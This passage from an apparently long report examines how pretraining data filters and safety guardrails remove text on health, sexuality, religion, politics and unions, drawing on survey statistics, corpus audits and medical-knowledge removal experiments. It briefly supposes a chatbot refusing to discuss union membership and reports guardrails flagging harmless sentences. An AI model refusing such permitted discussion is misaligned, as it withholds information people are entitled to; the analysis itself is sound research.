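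Its prediction about who will be missing is also firmer than its prediction about stance. Unions are institutions, so their websites would presumably survive. People who left a union because they resented the dues also write in the first person, so the filter could remove their documents too. If members' documents in the example averaged −0.2 instead of +0.5, the same filter would raise the overall mean from −0.08 to about −0.04, making the collection slightly more favourable to unions. If the two groups had the same average stance, the mean would not change, although the filter would still remove 28,000 members' documents.

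### Missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing, an approach that dates to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. When a developer deletes documents at random, whether a document is missing is unrelated to the data. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when their absence depends only on facts that remain on record, a confusing name because the absence does follow a pattern. The hardest case is data "missing not at random", where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record.

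If every document in the union collection had a reliable membership label, the filter would cause the milder problem. The developer would know that 30% of the members' documents and 90% of the others remained, and could give the remaining documents more weight to restore the original proportions, which would return the mean to 0.20.

Web text has no such label. The best evidence that a member wrote a document is usually a sentence such as "I joined last spring", and the filter deletes documents that contain it. A member's post that survives probably does not mention membership, so it looks like anyone else's. Without the label, a document's stance is still related to whether it was removed, but that relationship cannot be seen in the surviving text.

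Even a perfect membership label might not be enough to correct the mean. Suppose half of the members' documents are enthusiastic, with a stance of +0.8, and half are lukewarm, at +0.2. The enthusiasts write more about themselves, so the filter removes 80% of their documents and 60% of the lukewarm ones. The total removed is still 28,000, but the mean falls to 0.07. Weighting by membership would raise it only to 0.16, because the members' remaining documents are less enthusiastic on average than the ones the filter removed.

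Nobody can detect this from the sample alone. Meng explains that everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how R relates to Y. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point and estimates the correlation by comparing surveys with outside figures. Unlike survey researchers, developers have both the documents they kept and, until they delete them, the ones they removed, so they could calculate ρ directly.

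### Why a larger corpus does not help

If the developer downloads 10 million documents about unions instead of 100,000, and the filter removes the same shares, the mean still falls from 0.20 to 0.09. All three formulas contain shares, averages and correlations, but no absolute number of documents.

A larger collection does change the apparent precision. An analyst who mistook the remaining 66,000 documents for a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.091 ± 0.0015. With 6.6 million remaining documents, the margin would shrink to ± 0.00015. Both intervals miss the true value by a wide margin, and the larger collection gives more false confidence. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

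He also gives a formula for the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate, which is approximately:

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For the union example, this comes to about 5, so the 66,000 surviving documents estimate the mean stance no better than about five documents picked at random from the original 100,000. If stances varied more within the groups, so that σ was 0.5, the figure would be about 21. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400.

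These comparisons can exaggerate what filters do. The square-root term is about 10 for a survey of 1% of a population, which magnifies even a tiny correlation, but only about 0.25 for a filter that keeps 94% of a corpus, which shrinks it. With ρ = −0.005, the filter in the union example would move the mean stance by less than 0.001. An effective sample size can be small even when the error is too small to matter, just because a huge random sample would be extremely accurate.

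However, the relevant share is the one that survives within each subject. In the earlier example using the Japanese error rates, the filter removed less than 6% of a million documents, but more than half of those that dealt with the sensitive subjects without exposing anyone. The square-root term for that group is about 1.1. Someone who checked only the whole corpus could conclude that the filter was harmless.

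### The surveys of vaccine uptake

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 per round, and a panel run by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000.

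By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high. The small panel's estimate was 4.2 points too high, and the official figure lay within its margin of error in 10 of its 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's margins of error were too narrow to see on a graph, but Bradley and colleagues calculated that its effective sample size in April was below 10.

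A very weak correlation can cause such an error. The US has about 255 million adults, so 250,000 responses give a square-root term of about 32. If the vaccination rate is near one half, a correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to cause an error of 17 percentage points.

The Facebook survey's estimates were too high partly because it underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. They were underrepresented by nearly 20 points even after weighting, because the weights did not include education. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the Census Bureau weighted its results by education and race and they were still far too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and living in a rural area may also have contributed, and the survey's weights covered neither. In the terms above,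 the data were probably missing not at random.

The small panel tried to include people whom online surveys normally miss, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. In one round in March, only 21 of 995 respondents came from this group, and dropping them would have raised the estimate by half a point. Bradley and colleagues stress that this effect is too small to explain the panel's whole advantage, which they attribute to care at every stage. They also found that small samples are not better in themselves, since two of three other small or medium surveys missed the official figure.

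Two of the Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), defend it in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but say it was meant to detect trends and local outbreaks. A constant bias does little harm to that purpose. They measured how well the survey ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with official data was weak in March 2021, when similar rates made the states hard to rank, but reached 0.8 by early May. In simulations, ranking the states as accurately as the survey did took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

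So the same data were worth fewer than ten random responses for one question and thousands for another. Reinhart and Tibshirani conclude that the data defect correlation applies only to estimates of a population mean, and that no single number describes a survey's quality for every purpose. Bradley and colleagues also found better state rankings in May, but they point out that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so the bias was not constant. The evidence from both groups suggests that the Facebook survey was good for comparing states once their vaccination rates had diverged, but bad for measuring how many people were vaccinated.

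Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the calculated correlation includes every kind of error, so people who answer a question wrongly affect it as much as people who never answer. This matters for text because software that scores the stance of documents also makes mistakes. If it misreads first-person posts more often than official ones, a calculation of the filter's bias will partly measure the software's errors.

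### Where a language model differs from a survey

Neither the vaccine surveys nor the formulas prove that a filtered model will behave like a biased survey. The surveys are evidence about people answering questionnaires, and the formulas hold for any set of numbers.

A language model's output depends on the prompt it continues, so it need not match the mean of the training data. If a prompt reads like the start of a union member's account, the model draws mostly on what it learned from text by members. The filter left 12,000 such documents, and if it was no more likely to keep those by lukewarm members, their average stance is still +0.5. When the model writes as a member, it may therefore be about as favourable as before, though it has learned from fewer members' documents.

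The skew should appear mainly when the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so when the members' share falls from 40% to 18%, a base model that continues a neutral opening should adopt a member's point of view less often. Choosing only the most probable continuation could hide this change or exaggerate it. In the example, other writers are the majority both before and after filtering, so the most probable speaker remains a non-member. If members had written 60,000 documents and others 40,000, the same filter would leave 18,000 and 36,000, and the most probable speaker would change from a member to a non-member. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the change for open-ended prompts, but the figure of −0.109 describes the text and should not be expected from the model.

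Calling the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 a bias assumes that the original 100,000 documents are the right target population, but people who write about unions online are not a random sample of the public. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990), a US government working paper, treats a badly specified target population as a separate source of coverage error, which can arise before anyone draws a sample. It recommends writing down precisely whom a study is about.

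The choice of standard can reverse the conclusion about whether a filter made the data better or worse. Suppose the standard is the adult population, 10% of adults belong to a union, and members and non-members hold the same average views as their counterparts in the documents. The target mean is then 0.05. The unfiltered collection is too favourable to unions by 0.15, because members wrote 40% of it, while the filtered collection is too favourable by 0.04. By this standard, the filter improved the data by accident. Someone who wants a model to give a fair account of the arguments, regardless of their popularity, would need a different standard.

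The change that the filter causes does not depend on the choice of target. People who disagree about the target can still agree on the size of the change, because they can compare the collection before and after filtering. Whether the change is an error is partly a question of values. Disagreement about the target matters less for knowledge than for opinion. Suppose one in five of the members' documents, and one in a hundred of the others, describes how a dispute over shifts unfolds. Filtering reduces the number of such accounts from 8,600 to 2,940, whereas removing the same number of documents at random would have left about 5,700. A user who needs that information is worse off whatever the correct balance of opinion is.

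Models also generalise from related text, which weakens the prediction for common facts. A model trained without most text by union members can still learn voting rules from labour law, and learn about night shifts from nurses who never mention a union. Statisticians similarly estimate figures for a small area using information from comparable areas. The prediction is most reliable for details that only members wrote down, such as what a representative says in a first meeting or how colleagues react to someone who joins. Generalisation can also extend the harm from filtering to related subjects. Rathi and Radford's filters targeted medical text, but their models also lost some ability in biology. If most of the remaining text about unions comes from employers and lawyers, a model might answer questions about pay or workplace safety from their perspective.

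Post-training makes stance the hardest of the three outcomes to predict for a finished chatbot. A developer can train the model to present both sides of political questions, which could hide a filter's effect on the balance of its answers. Post-training is limited in much the same way as survey weighting, which can give participants more influence but cannot supply the answers of people who did not take part. Even a chatbot trained to be even-handed can represent a group's side well only if what its members say appears in the pretraining data, the post-training data or the user's prompt. The predictions about stance therefore apply mainly to base models, while those about lost first-hand knowledge should also hold for many finished chatbots.

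The formulas predict very little about whether a model will discuss a topic. A model trained on few sources may give vaguer answers, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss union membership could have trained on all 100,000 documents.

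## What audits find in the text that filters remove

The formulas for coverage bias require the rate at which each kind of text survives a filter. Auditors can measure this without training a model. They label unfiltered text by subject, author or the people it mentions, run the filter, and compare removal rates across the labelled groups.

The share of removed text that is medical is easily confused with the share of medical text that the filter removed, but only the second gives a retention rate. If a tenth of the removed documents are about medicine and a tenth of the whole collection is too, the filter removed medical documents at the same rate as everything else. If only a hundredth of the collection is medical, it removed them at ten times the overall rate.

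Most published audits examine filters for toxic language, sexual language or writing quality. These filters are similar to sensitive-category filters, but the audits' results only partly apply to them. The manual check of the Japanese detector for protected facts is more relevant, but it measured precision and gave no retention rates.

### The word list behind C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4, the corpus used to train the language model T5. C4's makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among other steps, they discarded every document that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, contains slurs but also the word "sex".

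Dodge and colleagues published a second version of C4 without the word-list filter. It has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in the filtered version. The filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule like this presumably removes handbooks and court rulings more often than shorter texts, whatever they are about.

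The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine and health, religion, infant care, or legal and political matters. The list therefore removed a good deal of harmless text, but these results don't show what share of all medical or religious text it removed.

For mentions of particular groups they did compare removal with the average. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "female", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each pattern and removal. This measure comes down to a ratio of two removal rates:

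PMI = log (removal rate of documents with the term / removal rate of all documents)

The measure is zero when the list removes documents containing a term as often as it removes other documents. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values. In a manual check of 50 documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Even for these terms, the list mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but the text it removed by mistake was about sexual orientation, a special category of personal data under Article 9 of the GDPR.

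The best-known result is that the word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model had assigned each document to the dialect it most resembled.

The gap is large, but the dialect labels are rough. The dialect model was trained on tweets and census data for the places they were sent from. It could have classed some web pages as African American English partly because they contained slang or swear words, which are also the kinds of words on the list. African American English also accounts for only 0.07% of the documents in the filtered corpus, or roughly 250,000.

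### Harm filters and mentions of women

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers keep harmful text out of pretraining data. They found eight approaches:

- training only on trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books
- picking web pages by a sign of approval, such as upvotes on Reddit
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
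- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
- lists of blocked websites
- human reviewers
- internal safety policies, which the reports describe only in general terms.

The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier also noticed that newer reports tend to disclose less than those from around 2021.

They then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found people's names in the text and matched them with Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. An average sample contained 128,025 such mentions. The table shows the percentages of mentions that each filter removed. In it, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

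| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
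| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make vulnerable groups even less visible in training data. Their figures support this for women, although Perspective hardly distinguishes between the groups. The pattern by origin is much less clear, because C4's word list removed more mentions of Western women than of post-colonial women.

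The overall shift is also small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after applying C4's word list. The filter that favours pages popular on Reddit would raise their share to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large in the opposite direction, but it would keep more than two thirds of the sentences that the harm filters flagged.

Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Part of the difference between men and women therefore comes from removing pornography, which many developers want to do. The audit also covers only people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it would not count the post by the nurse with multiple sclerosis from the earlier example.

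### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails. They searched 102,727 documents from the same snapshot of Common Crawl for sentences that mention people by gender or region of origin. They identified some of these people by name, as before, and others through words such as "transgender" or a nationality.

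The earlier test included three of the four filters: C4's word list, HateBase and the Dolma classifier. The fourth, HateBERT, is a language model trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from a safety research benchmark. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

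| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

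C4's word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The other three filters did not, and HateBase flagged transgender mentions less often because its slurs target other groups. How often a filter flags mentions of a group seems to depend mainly on which words its makers listed or which examples its classifier learned from.

The guardrails also agreed more with C4's word list than with any other filter. Stranisci and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The word list's kappa was about 0.5 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama-Guard. So if a developer filters training data with such a list and later adds such a guardrail, the model may learn less about a group, and the guardrail may then block some of what the model could still say.

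These percentages are not removal rates for ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged. In the earlier test on the same snapshot, C4's word list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions of named people. To get from one kind of figure to the other, one needs a number that the table lacks:

share of a group's sentences that the list flags = share that any filter flags × share of those that the list flags

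Suppose the filters together flag 10% of the sentences in each group. The word list then flags 4.85% of cisgender mentions and 7.68% of transgender ones. If the filters together flag only 5% of transgender mentions, the list's rate for them drops to 3.84%, below the cisgender rate. Nothing suggests this is the case, and the C4 results for sexual orientation point the other way. But the ratio of 1.6 between the two groups applies only to sentences that at least one filter flagged.

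The published rates do not quite fit this description either. If each sentence had set off at least one of the four filters, their rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3%. Perhaps the researchers used a different threshold for one of the classifiers when they selected the sentences. Whatever the reason, the direction of the differences is safer to rely on than their exact size.

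C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while HateBase flagged 0.2% and the two toxicity classifiers flagged very few. This suggests that the text is full of sexual words but free of abuse. A plausible source is a few adult websites that repeat similar descriptions sorted by nationality, though the audit does not establish this. The confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so they would be far too narrow if most of the sentences came from a few sites. Until someone counts the websites involved, the 99.3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary writing on Central America.

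The same doubt applies, less strongly, to mentions of transgender people, since the same words appear in pornography. The audit counts mentions, and someone who is not transgender may well have written a sentence about transgender people.

### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

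That figure probably makes the filters look worse than they are. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so clear cases are rarer among the 500 than among all flagged sentences. Two students from the same university project are also a narrow panel. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

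Annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information, 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. One sentence that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged described how doctors scrape rough skin off a wart to examine the blood clots inside. An annotator objected that people with warts would lose useful information.

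### Private facts that pass every filter

Besides removing harmless text about groups, harm filters let through private information about individuals. Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 further sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. Llama-Guard labelled 33.9% of its unsafe sentences as privacy problems, or roughly 1,300 to 3,700 sentences (0.5% to 1.4% of the total).

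No human reader confirmed how many of these sentences really exposed someone, and Llama-Guard's labels agreed only moderately with those of the other two guardrails. But checking sentences one at a time also misses cases where the name is in one sentence and the illness in another, as may well be true of the nurse's post. The true number could therefore be higher or lower.

Nobody built the four filters to find personal data, so a developer cannot count a harm filter as protection for individuals. The nurse's post contains no slurs or sexual vocabulary, so C4's word list would keep it, including her name, diagnosis and union membership. The same list would discard a clinic's anonymous leaflet on safe sex.

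### Individuals and organisations

No audit has tested the earlier hypothesis that privacy filters remove more personal testimony than institutional text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, but it studied six quality filters and four filters that identify English. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who ran each site, then ran the filters on one other page from the same site.

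The filters were slightly less likely to remove individuals' pages than organisations' pages. A set of rules developed for the language model Gopher, which check length, repetition and common English words, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Many organisations were shops, whose short product descriptions fail such rules, but nearly all the filters removed a smaller share of individuals' pages even within the same topic.

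So filters have no general tendency to remove personal writing. This does not refute the hypothesis about privacy filters, because a rule about page length does not depend on whether a page reveals an illness. People who run personal websites also differ as writers from people who post on patients' forums.

All five model-based quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, from 2022, similarly reports that a quality filter gave higher scores to student newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The filter's scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

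### Health and sexual health

The closest thing to a filter built on the law's own categories comes from research on online tracking. In *Identifying Sensitive URLs at Web-Scale*, Matic, Iordanou and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise web pages on legally sensitive subjects. It flagged more than 155 million of a billion addresses from Common Crawl, on over 4 million domains. A developer who used it as a topic filter would lose over 15% of the addresses, far more than with any of the harm filters, and some of the lost pages would identify nobody. Matic and colleagues were not preparing training data, so they did not study what a model would miss.

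For health, the evidence from quality filters is fairly reassuring. Lucy and colleagues grouped the websites into 50 topics. The Gopher rules removed 21% of the pages, less than average, in each of two medical groups, one about doctors and patients and the other about care and mental health. But two filters that select for text resembling Wikipedia removed 16% of the pages in a group about insurance, care and dentistry when the researchers set the threshold to remove 10% overall.

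Word lists put medical text at greater risk of removal, as the clusters from C4 show, and text on sexual health is at the greatest risk. None of these audits gives a removal rate for text on contraception, sexually transmitted infections or sex education. This rate would be easy to measure for C4, because the versions with and without the word list are both public.

The Japanese study is the only audit of an actual personal-data filter. Its researchers did not count the medical pages that the classifier kept, so the retention rate for medical text is unknown.

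### Religion

Religious text seems to survive quality filters well. In one test, Lucy and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that ignored subject matter would keep about 10% of every topic. A common classifier for identifying English kept 21% of the pages from sites about God and church and 32% of the pages by people who called themselves Christian. A filter based on similarity to Wikipedia kept 19% of the God and church pages. The English classifier presumably gives such sites high scores because they contain a lot of ordinary running prose, not because of their religious content. The keywords "God" and "church" suggest that the sites are mainly Christian, so the results are weak evidence about the sites of mosques or temples.

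The effect of harm filters on religious text has been studied less. The word list used to filter C4 removed a cluster of documents on religion, but it is unknown what share of all religious text they made up. Dodge and colleagues found that mentions of Muslims, Jews and Christians were less likely to be removed than mentions of sexual orientation. Stranisci and colleagues left religion for later work. None of these studies audits a filter that targets statements about a named person's faith, so it is unknown whether such a filter would remove believers' own accounts and keep encyclopedia entries.

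### Politics

Audit findings on political text differ by stage. Before training, several quality filters keep news and media pages at a much higher rate than pages overall. The filter that favours pages popular on Reddit kept 32% of news and media pages when it kept 10% of all pages. C4's word list removed some legal and political documents, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

Guardrails appear to be more of an obstacle to political speech than pretraining filters are. Among the sentences that no pretraining filter caught, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts were for political sensitivity. All three guardrails flagged one of these sentences, which accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, but an annotator wanted to keep it as a political point of view. Stranisci and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, which raises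 its figures.

An audit of political text should also compare the views in the text a filter removes with those in the text it keeps. Researchers already have tools for part of this. *Organize the Web* (2025) labels a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, and charts how the mix changes after quality filtering. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measures the political leaning of the text that developers train on. Neither paper measures the political leaning of the text that filters remove, so someone would have to combine their methods to find out whether a filter shifts the balance.

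### Trade unions

None of these audits reports a removal rate for text about trade unions, strikes or workplace disputes. Even the classifier built around legally sensitive subjects has no category for them. Its five categories are ethnicity, health, political beliefs, religion and sexual orientation, according to *The Silent Spill* (2026), a later study of web privacy. Yet IMDEA Networks' *Over 150 million websites among a billion tested include sensitive (and tracked)* (2020), an announcement of the work by one of the institutes involved, quotes the GDPR's list, which includes trade union membership.

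The closest evidence on unions is the finding on occupational prestige, which is only loosely related. If quality filters score the writing of people in less prestigious jobs slightly lower, they may also remove somewhat more of what those workers write about their unions. But many union members are teachers, nurses or civil servants, and filters probably score unions' official websites much like those of other associations. The classifier's omission could even benefit unions, because a developer who reused the classifier to exclude sensitive subjects would remove patients' forums but keep union members' forums, unless the members' posts also resembled political text.

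### From removal rates to a trained model

Dodge and colleagues wrote that the word list would directly cause models trained on C4 to perform poorly on text from and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the list. Stranisci and Hardmeier explicitly left the effect on trained models to future work.

Developers apply many filters in a row, but audits usually test them separately, which makes the combined effect hard to estimate. Suppose a quality filter keeps 79% of medical text and a privacy filter keeps 44%. If the two are unrelated, 35% of the text survives both. Up to 44% survives if they tend to remove the same pages, and as little as 23% if they tend to remove different ones. The amount removed also depends on each filter's settings. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a standard set of quality rules would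 have kept 32.6% of their Common Crawl documents, while their own relaxed version kept 87.3%.

A removal rate also counts every deleted document equally, regardless of how much its text would have added. Many documents on the web are copies. When Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, the number of documents fell from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. A model loses nothing if a filter deletes the fifth copy of a leaflet on multiple sclerosis, but it may lose a great deal if the filter deletes the only detailed account of how a hospital's union settled a dispute over night shifts.

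C4 left one visible trace in T5. The model's developers built its vocabulary from the filtered English text, which never contained the word "sex", so T5 has to process the word as two fragments, "s" and "ex". That alone does not show whether filtering made T5 worse at answering questions about sexual health. Testing this requires training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text and giving them the same questions.

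## What training experiments show about lost knowledge

An audit can show that a filter removes half of the medical text in a corpus, but a model may still learn the same facts from other text. Testing whether the model lost medical knowledge requires a paired design, which compares two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered. If the gap between their answers is too large to be chance, the filter caused it.

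Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used models trained on records of chess games to test whether such a gap could come merely from having less training signal. When they withheld 90% of the signal at positions where the king is in check, the models took longer to learn how to get out of check. Withholding the same amount at random positions made no difference.

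Most of the direct evidence on the special categories concerns health. The health evidence comes from experiments in which safety researchers filtered out text on medical topics as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. None of the experiments below removed text because it dealt with religion, politics or unions.

### A model trained without medicine

Rathi and Radford published the most detailed experiment in January 2026. They trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web text to be worth testing. Their filter targeted information useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs and human physiology. Their definition of medicine did not include mental illness, pregnancy, childcare or public health.

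About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical word, but the document classifier flagged 18% as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the unfiltered text, on text filtered by document, and on text filtered by token, using both loss masking and removal.

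The largest filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

The models also answered open-ended health questions that people commonly search for online, and another language model graded the answers. Token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or as little as a twentieth as often according to one chart's caption. Document filtering reduced accuracy less. The grading was lenient, since an answer could count as correct without addressing the question.

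When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but confused botulism with salmonella and other kinds of food poisoning. One of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model gave temperature thresholds of 40°F and 70°F, as if "cold" referred to the weather.

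All of these answers were confident and mostly fluent, and none indicated that the model didn't know. The weaker filter may produce the more dangerous mistakes, because someone with no medical training could easily believe its answer about salmonella, while few people would believe that bullying causes botulism.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known result concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A lower loss on medical articles means better predictions, which usually go together with more medical knowledge.

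Loss falls steadily as developers spend more computation on training. Rathi and Radford could therefore estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles only as well as a filtered one does:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

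These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and a 7,000-fold difference in computation corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with about 330 million. The figure of 7,000 is a rough estimate, because 22 million parameters is smaller than any model in the series.

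The filtered model did not take 7,000 times as long to train. Even 7,000 times the computation would not be enough for it to catch up, because filtered models also improve more slowly on medical text. The two ratios probably also exaggerate the difference between the methods, because token filtering acts directly on the loss for medical words. Partly for this reason, Rathi and Radford also tested the models with questions. Both methods brought scores on the two medical exams close to chance.

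### Why the gap grows with the model

The slowdown was greater for larger models. An unfiltered model keeps learning from medical text throughout training, while a filtered one can learn only from the medical information that appears in other text.

Marosi and Antal describe this with a simple formula for a model that trains on only a share f of the examples of some skill:

odds with share f = f × odds with all examples + (1 − f) × odds with none

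Odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The first term is what the model learns from the skill's own examples, and the second is what it learns elsewhere.

Early in training, the odds for small chess models trained with no examples were about 13% of the odds for those trained with all examples. Late in training, they were only about 1.4%, because the models trained with all examples had improved more. Larger models get further in training, so they show a wider gap.

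The formula also worked for models with 7 billion parameters that had trained on 30% of the statements about countries' capitals. It was much less accurate for several other skills until Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters, so it gives at best a rough estimate for medicine. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse at larger scale, because a very capable model might learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses.

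### How little text brings the knowledge back

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. Its document filter caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.

Loss on correct answers to exam-style questions is a more sensitive measure than the number of right answers. In the largest document-filtered model, this loss rose by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for other subjects. The rise in biology means that each token of a correct answer got, on average, about 64% of its former probability. Multiple-choice scores like those in the earlier experiment can easily miss such considerable damage to a neighbouring field.

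Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a large collection of medical research articles, until they predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest document-filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about 0.0005% of the text used in pretraining. The token-filtered model needed 230,000. Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which combines document filtering with occasional training steps that push the model away from medical text, raised the figure to 2.09 million.

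The answers to medical questions show that a filtered model cannot recover its medical knowledge from one book, although these numbers suggest it can. The table gives the results for models with 521 million parameters. The last two columns show how much the loss on correct medical answers exceeded the unfiltered model's.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Extra loss after |
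|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 120,000 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 180,000 | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 1,580,000 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After fine-tuning, the document-filtered model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, but it was slightly worse at answering medical questions than it had been before fine-tuning. It had presumably learned how researchers write rather than much medicine, since the fine-tuning text was too short to contain most of the facts that a licensing exam covers.

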